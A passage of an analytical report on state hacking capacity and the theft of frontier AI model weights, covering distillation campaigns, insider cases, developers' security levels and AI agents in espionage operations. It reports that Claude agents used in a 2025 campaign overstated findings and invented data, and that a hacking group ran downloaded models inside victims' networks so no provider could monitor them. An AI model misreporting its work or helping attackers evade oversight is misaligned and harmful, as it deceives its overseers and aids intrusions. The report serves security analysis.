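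None of the cases above involved a state copying the weights of a leading model. This is only weak evidence that no state has done it, because such a theft is easy to miss and a developer that discovered one might have commercial or national security reasons not to disclose it.

### Copying a model through its answers

The largest documented effort to copy American models uses engineers rather than hackers. It relies on distillation, in which a company sends a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often distill their own models, but most leading American companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

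In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). According to the agencies, the companies have taken billions of tokens (pieces of text slightly shorter than a word) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of material from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI development and say it makes training a leading model much faster and cheaper.

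The advisory says the distillation happened "likely with Chinese government awareness," which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it. Officials may know about it and let it continue, as Russian officials do with many criminals. The named participants are commercial companies with their own reasons to want better models, so the campaigns may take no time from the MSS or the military.

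Some dates in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after the first release of R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, or combined evidence from different periods. This doesn't refute the main accusation, and the agencies probably have intelligence that they can't publish. But the US government is also trying to protect its companies' lead. China rejected similar accusations from the White House in April.

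Distillation costs far less than a major hacking operation. If a company paid $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $250,000, or 2.5 percent of the maximum budget for an OC4 operation. The company would also need engineers and computing power for training, but it would need those to develop a model anyway. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies lower the price further by sharing subscriptions among teams of developers.

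American developers are trying to make the answers less useful to competitors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a much longer company document, says Anthropic tested its defenses by training models on records of Claude's work, with and without measures that replace some of Claude's reasoning with summaries. The models trained with the measures in place improved clearly less at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic concedes that the defenses are "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them, and it had applied the newest ones only to Fable 5.

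Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement in a high-risk skill, so a copier may need little material. A campaign of one million exchanges could be up to 100 times the 10,000-transcript threshold, depending on how many exchanges are in a transcript.

### Insiders and vendors

An employee can take files that an outside hacker might spend a year trying to reach. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential documents about the chips and software in the company's AI data centers. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he took the files while negotiating a job with one Chinese technology company and later founding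 another.

Ding took designs for the systems that train and run AI models, not the weights of a model. Such designs could help China build its own AI data centers, which a stolen model would not do. The jury convicted him of espionage because it believed he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The convictions don't establish that an intelligence service recruited him, and he had plenty of his own reasons to take the files because he had founded a Chinese AI company.

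The Linwei Ding case apparently took no capacity away from China's hacking program. Even if an intelligence officer had recruited him, the officer would probably have come from a different part of the service than the hackers. But to use an insider, a state has to find someone with the right access who is willing to take the risk, and each developer has a limited number of such people.

Attackers can also reach a developer through the outside firms that work for it. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at companies that label its training data had gained unauthorized use of its models. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic was keeping that model from the public. It found out about the access only because of an outside tip,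 and cut the contractors off within 90 minutes. They didn't get any weights, and there is no sign that a state was involved.

### What only theft provides

These routes reduce the need for state hackers, especially if the customer is a Chinese company that wants a good commercial model. Distillation can bring such a company's model closer to the leading American models without risking a spy's exposure or using up a zero-day. MSS officers in Zhejiang might reasonably conclude that DeepSeek is doing well enough without their help.

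Distillation is a poorer substitute for theft when an intelligence service wants a powerful hacking model. It transfers only some of the original's abilities, and only from models that the copier can use. Developers can also block the copier's accounts and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A thief with the weights could run the model in secret and try to train it to stop refusing. A thief could also steal models that the developer hasn't released.

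Stealing a model's weights can give an attacker much more than distilling the model from its answers. Because of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, Anthropic offers it by invitation only. Fable 5, which is on general sale, has the same weights but blocks more kinds of requests. An attacker who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, while distilling Fable 5 would capture only its answers to requests that aren't blocked.

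The blogger who summarized Anthropic's report thinks that GLM 5.3 is just as capable as Mythos 5 and freely available. GLM models come from Z.AI, one of the six companies accused of distillation. If the blogger is right, the MSS already has a comparable model and would gain little by stealing an older American one. It would gain more by stealing the next model or the training methods behind it. Other testing has generally found the best open models some months behind the leaders, so a theft might still save the MSS that time.

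Better defenses against distillation could increase hacking. Anthropic argues in the August report that stealing a model's weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers check customers' identities more carefully and make their models harder to distill. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a Chinese company that loses access to Claude can't necessarily get the MSS to steal it. Whoever controls hackers capable of the theft has to want the model enough to pass up other targets. Distillation also apparently still works well enough that the incentive to steal weights instead is probably weak so far.

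### How well are the developers protected?

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale. Faisal (2026) gives the fullest retelling in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, and notes that Reuters could not verify the story.

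RAND's 2024 study of model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels that match five levels of attacker. A developer at security level 3 should be able to stop most attacks by groups such as major criminal gangs (OC3), but not a standard state operation (OC4). A developer at level 4 should be able to stop most standard state operations, so a state would probably need a top-priority operation (OC5) to succeed.

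Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had done them without access to the company's internal systems. That objection is fair, but an outsider could miss a weakness as easily as a strong defense. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3.

But Anthropic agrees that it can't reliably stop a capable state. In a February 2026 report, it said that its protections for its more capable models were not meant to stop state-sponsored programs that specifically target the company. The exclusion also covers about ten other groups with state-level resources, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle weights. Anthropic said that defending against such attackers would take more investment in security than it had made so far. Its *Risk Report* (2026),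 published in August, keeps state attackers out of scope and adds that no leading developer meets the standard for stopping them. Anthropic doesn't claim to be at level 4, so the dispute is mainly about whether it has reached level 3.

These admissions are the best evidence on the subject because they make the company look worse, so it had little reason to invent them. Anthropic's claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because it can't know their defenses as well as its own and it looks better if nobody else has done more. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers could do much more. In her view, their spending on security doesn't match their warnings about the risks of AI.

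The number of people a state needs to attack an AI developer depends heavily on the developer's security level. The table below uses six months for RAND's "several months" and three years for its "several years".

| Developer's security level | Attack it should usually stop | Next larger attack | Work in the larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | OC2, one professional for several weeks | OC3, ten people for several months | 5 person-years |
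| 3 | OC3 | OC4, 100 people for a year | 100 person-years |
| 4 | OC4 | OC5, 1,000 people for several years | 3,000 person-years |

If a developer is at level 3 instead of level 4, a state may need about 100 person-years of work instead of 3,000. Needing less skill could matter even more than needing less work, because even China probably has few of the experts that an OC5 operation needs. If the developer is below level 3, a good team of ten might have a chance.

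These numbers are only rough guides. RAND's levels are broad, so an attack on a developer at level 3 might need 30 people rather than 100. A developer that can't stop most OC4 operations might also still stop some. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave its most sensitive systems, so a thief would need longer to copy several terabytes of weights and would be easier to catch. The company has blacked out its caveats about six of the ten protections it lists, so outsiders can't judge how well the whole set works.

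A test in September 2026 suggests that some parts of a developer's network take far less effort to break into. Three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of one of Anthropic's models, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They were taking part in a program that invites people to look for flaws (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). Their team was smaller than the ten people in an OC3 attack, but breaking into a company's network does not necessarily give access to its model weights, which developers try to guard more closely.

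The developers' growth gives attackers more places to try. Anthropic says that new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and a thief may need to get into only one site that holds the weights. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study that found the leading data centers open to theft and sabotage. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the study, warned that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary security level. If he is right, developers can't fix the problem just by hiring more security staff.

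The same study found that relatively cheap attacks could disable a data center for months. A state that only wanted to slow down an American developer might therefore need much less capacity than one that wanted to copy its models.

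## Do AI agents remove the shortage of hackers?

An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using other software. A hacking program short of operators can give some of their work to agents and run more operations with the same people. If that works well enough, the number of trained hackers becomes a much poorer guide to what a state can do. The best-documented attempt by a state-linked group to use agents this way is more than a year old, and criminals have since gone further.

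### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to try to hack roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins, or about one target in six if that means five.

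Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting the actual break-in or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving its work. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. At those ratios, one person could supervise 18 to 30 such jobs at once if no two needed attention at the same time.

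These examples leave out some slow parts of the job. The group had to build the system that gave Claude its tasks and then check the results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported stolen passwords that didn't work, and important discoveries that turned out to be public information. If an agent reports 20 successes, only five are real, and each report takes an operator an hour to check, the operator spends four hours checking for every real success.

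Some outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as automated as Anthropic said. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Others compared the AI to hacking tools that had automated parts of the work for decades. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other companies could check. It based its 80 to 90 percent figure on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which are good evidence that a machine entered most of the commands but only a rough measure of how the work was split between the AI and people. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in Claude seeming capable, although a report that Chinese spies used it does the company some harm.

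The low success rate is a better reason for caution than the disputed percentage. Suppose a team could attack six targets without AI and get into three, or attack 30 in the same time with AI and get into five. AI would multiply its attempts by five but increase its break-ins by only two-thirds. Nobody outside the group knows what it could have done without Claude.

### Five times, ten times or much less

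If people still do 20 percent of the work that an operation used to take, the same staff can run at most five times as many operations. The maximum is one divided by the share of the work that people still do, so the last few percentage points of automation matter most. Going from 90 percent automation to 99 percent would raise the maximum from ten times as many operations to a hundred times.

These maximums apply only if Anthropic's estimate covers all the work. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so it couldn't have counted the hours of a linguist, a payroll clerk or an engineer who used the stolen files. The table shows how the maximum falls when tactical work is only part of an operation's labor, assuming that operators whose time the AI frees can take over some of the other jobs.

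| Tactical work as a share of all labor | AI does 80 percent of it | AI does 90 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 5 times as many operations | 10 times |
| 75 percent | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 50 percent | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 25 percent | 1.25 times | 1.3 times |

Of the 8,400 people in North Korea's hacking program, 20 to 39 percent are hackers in the strict sense. If agents took over 80 to 90 percent of the hackers' work and none of the support staff's, the country could run about 1.2 to 1.5 times as many operations. That would be a big improvement for a government that needs years to train a hacker, but far less than a tenfold increase.

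The gain can be smaller still if freed operators can't do the other jobs. Suppose a unit has enough operators for ten operations a year, its leaders will approve 12, and its analysts can handle the results of 15. Agents that multiply the operators' output by five would let them carry out 50, but the unit will still run only 12, an increase of 20 percent. If its leaders approve everything, it can run 15 before the analysts fall behind. A shortage of access or exploits, which limits many of the hardest operations, can limit the unit in the same way.

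### Agents that find flaws and read files

That example assumes that agents help only with break-ins, but they also do some of the work that would otherwise become the next bottleneck. In the 2025 campaign, Claude worked with the least supervision when sorting stolen data. It picked out a technology company's proprietary information and ranked its findings by intelligence value. The Hainan group kept recruiting translators for this kind of work, and the contractor i-Soon offered a range of document-sorting software for it.

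Agents have begun to look for zero-days too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, that included two undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organizations, and part of its research into software flaws continued while its members were away. One automated process found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The 151 companies that supply the MSS's database together hand over about 12 critical flaws a month. This comparison overstates the group's output, because its findings were only possible flaws and Anthropic doesn't say how serious they were. But the group confirmed some previously unknown flaws in its own lab. If students can do this, top exploit developers may no longer be as scarce as they were in 2025.

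Google's counts of zero-days in use suggest the same thing. Google saw 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). But August is only one month, and the total doesn't show how many of the flaws AI found or which of the attackers were states.

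The Changsha group's members still had to decide where to spend their own time. Their agents probed foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, but Anthropic says the members did hands-on work only against victims inside China. Perhaps they found those victims easier, or a customer wanted them targeted. Agents alone worked on most of the 50 targets.

Established state hackers are also using agents. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments consider part of the SVR. The hackers targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took email records from at least eight. AI organized hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material, checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's tools, and rebuilt any that were detected. Public exposure, such as Mandiant's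 report on the Shanghai unit, disrupts a group much less if agents can rebuild its tools.

Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. Its cases support this for ordinary targets, although the company chose those cases because they were unusual. One case also shows that attacking many companies is not always enough to reach a particular target. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. The attacker stole working credentials from at least one company that sells AI products, but every attempt to get at the model failed.

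### Running the AI on the victim's computers

Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts after both of these investigations. A state that depends on an American AI service can therefore suddenly lose part of its hacking capacity. In September 2026, Google reported a way around this. It suspects that a China-linked group it calls UNC6508 ran freely downloadable AI models inside cloud networks the group had already broken into. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, explains that the victims supplied the computing power and that no commercial AI provider could monitor the requests. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

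UNC6508 has targeted academic, medical and military research organizations in North America since 2023, and in some cases stayed in their networks for more than a year. It has also sought proprietary AI research. Such a group may care more about privacy than computing power, since a state can usually pay for computers. Using a victim's hardware is risky, because a research institute that notices unexplained use of its most expensive chips may investigate and find the intruders. The group also gives up some quality by using downloadable models.

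Google added in the same report that it had not seen anyone use a fully automated attack system against real targets. A different China-linked group had used Google's Gemini model to design one, but Google shut down the group's accounts while it was still trying to build the system, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

The statement was out of date within ten weeks. On November 16 Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI carried out with no person involved at any stage. The comments in the code were in Russian, but Google didn't name a group or state. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google also mentioned a China-linked group that was still building an automated system, probably for espionage.

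When nobody has to supervise individual attacks, the number of victims depends on computing power and on how many vulnerable targets exist. People still have to build the system, maintain it and use the results. Otto reports that the tools leave a lot of evidence. A criminal who wants to break into thousands of poorly protected websites can accept that, but an intelligence service that hopes to stay inside a ministry's network for two years probably can't, and would have to put people back in charge of the delicate parts.

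### Cheaper AI

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if the AI for an operation costs $100,000 today, AI of the same quality would cost about $7,700 in a year and $600 in two years.

If the operation also spends $1 million on people, the first year's price drop cuts its total cost by only about 8 percent. Cheaper AI is more useful for trying more targets than for saving money. A service that once sent agents against 30 targets could send them against 390 for the same money, though its operators would have to approve and check 13 times as much work.

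The price of a fixed level of ability may also be the wrong price to track. As defenses improve, last year's model may no longer be good enough to breach them, and attackers will want the newest one. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarizes Google's finding that black-market prices for stolen access to AI services more than doubled in 2026. Criminals evidently still value the restricted commercial models, even though they can download others for free.

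### Faster and cheaper, but not new

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of the hacking tools involved.

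Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that software makers were finding and fixing flaws at record rates, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, who said the Linux project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. The two statements are compatible, because agents may have carried out some attacks that people would previously have done by hand. AI-assisted attacks could then rise sharply while the total rose much less. Exploitation could also have increased, but more slowly than fixes.

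Serious incidents in Britain had not visibly surged by the spring of 2026, several months after Anthropic's first report. In April Horne described their number as "fairly steady" and said that most came directly from states, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*. The services behind them probably hadn't become five times as productive, though they could have been using the extra capacity elsewhere or hiding it very well.

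The models have improved since. On December 1 the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the institute had planted no flaw for the models to find. The agency's finding that attacks were not novel is about what attackers did that autumn, probably with cheaper and weaker models than these, so we can't infer from it what a state could do with the best models of December.

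### Small programs and large ones

Labor-saving technology should help most where workers are scarcest. If AI let 20 people do the work of 100, North Korea's hackers could staff 85 to 165 standard state operations (OC4) at once instead of 17 to 33. That would reach RAND's estimate for the top cyber-capable nations. China already has enough people for far more operations than that, so saving labor matters less for China.

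But China has more of what agents still need. It has a national supply of software flaws, access to networks that its hackers broke into years ago, and many engineers and companies that can use stolen technology. Chinese companies also make some of the best downloadable models, which the country's services can adapt without asking anyone abroad. North Korean and Iranian hackers can download the same models, but they may have trouble getting enough chips to run thousands of agents. For a time in 2026, Iran's hackers struggled even to get a working internet connection.

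Small programs probably gain more in proportion to their size, while China gains more in total. The balance depends on which jobs AI does well. Agents that only replace ordinary operators would help North Korea and Iran catch up in simple attacks. If agents also became first-rate exploit developers, they would ease the shortage that most likely limits China's top-priority operations (OC5), and China has the staff and money to use the exploits immediately. Russia falls in between because its services have skilled hackers and, as the Midnight Blizzard case suggests, already use agents, but many of its technology workers have left.

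Contractors could gain too. Agents might let the less skilled majority at a company like i-Soon do difficult work for the first time, which would give police bureaus more for their money. But agents could also put such companies out of business if a bureau's own officers can do the same job with a downloaded model.

### Does automation lower the opportunity cost?

AI can reduce the number of hackers an attack needs without reducing the revenue the state gives up to carry it out. In 2025, every hundred North Korean hackers stole an average of $61 million to $119 million in cryptocurrency. If AI lets 20 of them attack a technology company where it used to take 100, and doesn't make them better at stealing cryptocurrency, the regime gives up a fifth as much revenue, or $12 million to $24 million. If AI also makes them five times as productive at theft, the regime gives up as much as before.

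The opportunity cost of attacking a new target falls when a program runs out of good alternatives. If a unit ranks 50 possible targets by value and has capacity for only the top ten, a new target would have to displace the tenth. If AI increases that capacity fivefold, the unit can attack all 50, and the new target displaces only the fiftieth, which may be a minor trade association of little value. North Korea may reach that point fairly soon, because the number of exchanges worth robbing is limited.

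Espionage has a longer list of worthwhile targets, but the same few ministers have limited time to read the resulting reports. A foreign minister with an hour a day for reading gets much less than five times the value from five times as many stolen diplomatic cables.

### Defenders have agents too

Attackers gain less from AI if each success becomes harder. If the same staff can make five times as many attempts but each success takes twice as many, they get two and a half times as many successes. If each success takes five times as many attempts, they get no more successes than before. A program that refused to use AI would then get only a fifth as many successes as before, so no program could safely ignore AI.

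AI has helped software makers find flaws, and record numbers of fixes should make states' stockpiled exploits stop working sooner. But fixes also give attackers information about the flaws, and attackers can now respond quickly. After the makers of PHP, software that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. AI probably wrote many of them, and most didn't work.

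The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that an attacker's agent can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because it either gets in or doesn't. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has made a network safer, and a mistake can shut down the systems it is supposed to protect. A person therefore has to consider each important change and answer for it, so the number of people available limits defenders much as it limits attackers.

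Chismon's argument is strongest for large, old networks where any change might break something. It is weaker for finding flaws before software goes on sale, where a failed test harms nobody, and for spotting intruders, where an agent can raise an alarm without changing anything. The current hacking tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be quieter. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a system that will use agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon says nobody should rely on automated defense yet.

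Defenders will also automate at very different speeds. A large cloud company can test a fix and install it across its servers within hours, while a provincial ministry may run the same outdated software for years. AI has probably already made the ministry much easier to break into. An attack on the cloud company may soon need more skilled work than it did before either side had agents.

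## Does limited capacity cap attacks on AI developers?

A state with a fixed number of hackers can attack AI developers more only by attacking something else less. China's other work would largely protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic if its program had two targets, but a simple model suggests it would protect them very little if the program had fifty.

### Dividing teams among targets

Suppose a state has E hacking teams and n targets, each worth v to it. If it sends e teams against a target, its chance of success is 1 − exp(−e/20). One team has a 4.9 percent chance, and 30 teams have a 77.7 percent chance. Each extra team adds less than the one before, and the thirty-first adds only 1.1 percentage points.

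The state's expected gain from a target is v × (1 − exp(−e/20)). Its marginal gain, or what a little more effort would add, is the derivative of that expression:

(v/20) × exp(−e/20)

If the marginal gain is higher at one target than at another, the state does better by moving teams from the second to the first. Each move lowers the marginal gain at the target the teams join and raises it at the one they leave, so the state should keep moving teams until the marginal gain is equal at every target it attacks. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game*, a 2022 paper on attackers and defenders with limited budgets, also assumes diminishing returns to effort.

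For two targets A and B, equal marginal gains mean that

e(A) − e(B) = 20 × ln(v(A)/v(B))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Targets of equal value get equal numbers of teams. If A is worth twice as much as B, it gets 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9, more teams.

Now suppose every target has 30 teams and one of them, an AI developer, doubles in value.

| Program | Change at the developer | Change at each other target | Chance of success against the developer |
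|---|---|---|---|
| 2 targets, 60 teams in total | +6.9 teams | −6.9 teams | 84.2 percent |
| 50 targets, 1,500 teams in total | +13.6 teams | −0.28 teams | 88.7 percent |
| Any number of targets, with hiring at constant cost | +13.9 teams | None | 88.8 percent |

With two targets, the state can assign 13.9 more teams to the developer than to the other target only by moving 6.9 teams from that target. With 50 targets, the teams come from the other 49, so each loses fewer. If the state can hire teams at a constant cost, it adds them wherever the marginal gain exceeds that cost. The other targets then keep their teams, because nothing has changed there.

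A fixed limit on the total number of teams therefore barely protects a target that is a small part of the portfolio. With 50 targets, the limit keeps only 0.28 teams away from the developer and lowers the chance of a successful attack by about a tenth of a percentage point. Outsiders would hardly notice the reduced effort against the other targets, which fits the past cases in which states took on new targets without visibly dropping old ones.

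These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how a state's chance of success rises with the number of teams, and the 20 in the formula is a convenient choice. A different choice would change how many teams move. But with 50 targets of equal value and difficulty, the number of teams assigned to attack the developer would still rise by 98 percent as much as it would with unlimited hiring.

The limit matters more when many targets become more valuable at once. If eight developers among the 50 targets double in value, each gains 11.6 teams and each of the other 42 targets loses 2.2. If all 50 double in value, as might roughly happen in a war, each target keeps the same number of teams because the total is fixed.

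A target can also suddenly go from no attention to a lot. If a state has 30 teams on each of 50 ordinary targets, it assigns none to a developer worth less than 22 percent as much as one of those targets, because even the first team would achieve more elsewhere. If the developer's value rises from 20 to 40 percent of an ordinary target's, it gets about 11 teams. Something like this may be happening in China. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US commission that China had little reason to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing.

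Better defenses have the opposite effect. If a developer halves an attacker's chance of success at every level of effort, the state should respond as if the developer had lost half its value. A developer that doubles in value must therefore halve its attackers' chances just to avoid drawing more teams. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that experts at a January 2026 workshop feared security at the leading AI companies was not keeping up with the value of their model weights.

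### When other targets do protect a developer

The model treats the state as one manager who can send any team anywhere, but a bureau with its own budget may have to pull teams from its own other targets. Suppose ten bureaus each have 150 teams and five targets, and the AI developer is one bureau's target. When the developer doubles in value, the bureau assigns 11.1 more teams to it, compared with 13.6 under a single manager, and each of the bureau's other four targets loses 2.8. Even this small bureau has an 87 percent chance of success against the developer. Separate budgets protect the developer much only if each bureau has very few targets, or if the chief of the bureau responsible for it has no use for an AI model.

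Skills can be a tighter limit than the number of teams. If only ten of the teams working on other targets know how to attack an AI developer, the state can move at most ten to that work. Hiring doesn't remove this limit quickly. China's contractors have spare people for ordinary work, but the price of first-rate exploit developers rises as any state hires more of them.

The model also assumes that the first team sent against a target is the most useful one. But a small force may have no chance against a well-defended developer. Suppose an attack needs 100 teams, and the state takes two from each of 50 ordinary targets. Its chance of success at each target falls from 77.7 to 75.3 percent, so across all 50 it gives up about 1.2 times the value of one ordinary target. If the attack has an even chance of working, the developer must be worth at least 2.3 times as much as an ordinary target to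 justify it. A program with only 60 teams couldn't make the attack, however valuable the developer was.

Finally, the model adds up the value of each success, although a state that has stolen one leading AI model may gain little from stealing a similar one. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) examines an attacker who needs only one success, using a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. The attacker's best strategy is to put everything into one battlefield chosen at random, while the defender protects all of them equally. The defender does as badly as if the attacker's budget were multiplied by the number of battlefields. With eight battlefields and equal budgets, the defender can expect a sixteenth of the maximum payoff.

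Spies would look for the weakest developer instead of choosing one at random. Each developer also pays for its own security, so a well-protected company can't move its guards to a weaker competitor. A state that wants only one good model therefore needs much less capacity than it would need to attack every developer.

### Eight developers and a hundred slots

RAND believes the top cyber-capable nations can carry out more than 100 standard state operations (its OC4 level) a year. One such operation a year against each of eight leading AI developers would use at most 8 percent of that capacity. A state could free up that capacity by dropping its least valuable operations.

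The answer changes if the hundred operations are a worldwide total, which is how Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, reads RAND's estimate. RAND's wording allows either reading. If five countries shared the hundred equally, each would have 20. Attacking all eight developers would then take 40 percent of a country's slots, but attacking one would take only 5 percent.

Several attempts are also more likely than one to produce a success. If each of eight operations independently had a 10 percent chance of success, there would be a 57 percent chance that at least one worked. In practice the outcomes wouldn't be fully independent, because the developers use some of the same software and suppliers.

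By contrast, RAND thinks the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations (OC5). If a handful means three to seven, a single attack on an AI developer would take up 14 to 33 percent of that capacity for several years. The state would have to give up another operation its leaders cared about a great deal, such as one against an enemy's nuclear program.

The comparison that applies depends on the developer's defenses. An attack should need only one of the hundred slots if the developer is at RAND's security level 3, but one of the handful if it is at level 4.

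Some experts RAND interviewed thought the level 3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no defense could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. If the first group is right, China may have to use its scarcest people even against a developer with fairly ordinary protection.

How often a state attacks is also only part of the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they would do. Limited capacity mainly affects how often they attack. If a company would probably lose its model weights to the first good attempt, a state that makes one attempt a year instead of eight is still a serious danger to it.

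### The case that capacity is no obstacle

US officials have often described Chinese espionage as if it had no practical limit. Christopher Wray claimed that Chinese hackers outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by 50 to 1, and said that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation "every 12 hours". *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) cites the remark about investigations in arguing that Chinese intelligence is very likely already targeting American AI companies.

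One investigation every 12 hours comes to 730 a year. But counterintelligence investigations also cover recruiters and disloyal employees, and the FBI may open several investigations into one Chinese operation or investigate suspicions that prove false. The figure is therefore a better measure of the FBI's workload than of China's spare capacity.

In April 2026 a former CIA officer told senators that China had the "largest intelligence apparatus in the world", according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. Size alone doesn't show that China has people to spare, since a large service can be fully occupied. The allocation model supports the officials' conclusion better than their numbers do, because even a fully occupied service can free up capacity by diverting a little effort from each of many targets.

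Former officials made a similar case to the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, who had worked on homeland security for George W. Bush, said that China's MSS would now be looking at the companies that build leading models, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). He was judging what a sensible spy agency would do, and gave no evidence that the MSS had been ordered to do it. Defenders face opportunity costs too. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that fighting terrorism after 2001 had taken American resources away from tracking Chinese spies in US companies.

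The most detailed forecast of a theft comes from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. In Dean's supplement on security, China steals the weights of the leading American model in early 2027. Dean expected the leading US developer to be at about security level 2 at the end of 2025, level 3 at the end of 2026 and level 5 at the end of 2027. His levels are somewhat stricter than RAND's. To reach a level, a developer must have a 95 percent chance of stopping a given class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months.

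The scenario therefore has China attack a company at about level 3, where a standard operation could be enough. Dean doesn't estimate how many hackers China has or what other work they would have to give up, and he hardly needs to at that level of security. He expects training secrets to be even easier to steal. He estimates that the most important recent ones fit into 10 kilobytes and that about 2,000 employees of the leading company would have broad access to them at the end of 2026. He expects them to be protected at level 2 then, so a team of about ten professionals might succeed.

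Dean drew partly on polls of people at security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents (78 percent) agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from a US company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. In January 2025, a group of about ten estimated a 47 percent chance that the US government would discover such a theft within a month, and a 51 percent chance that an American government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person. Their estimate for a Chinese project was 32 percent.

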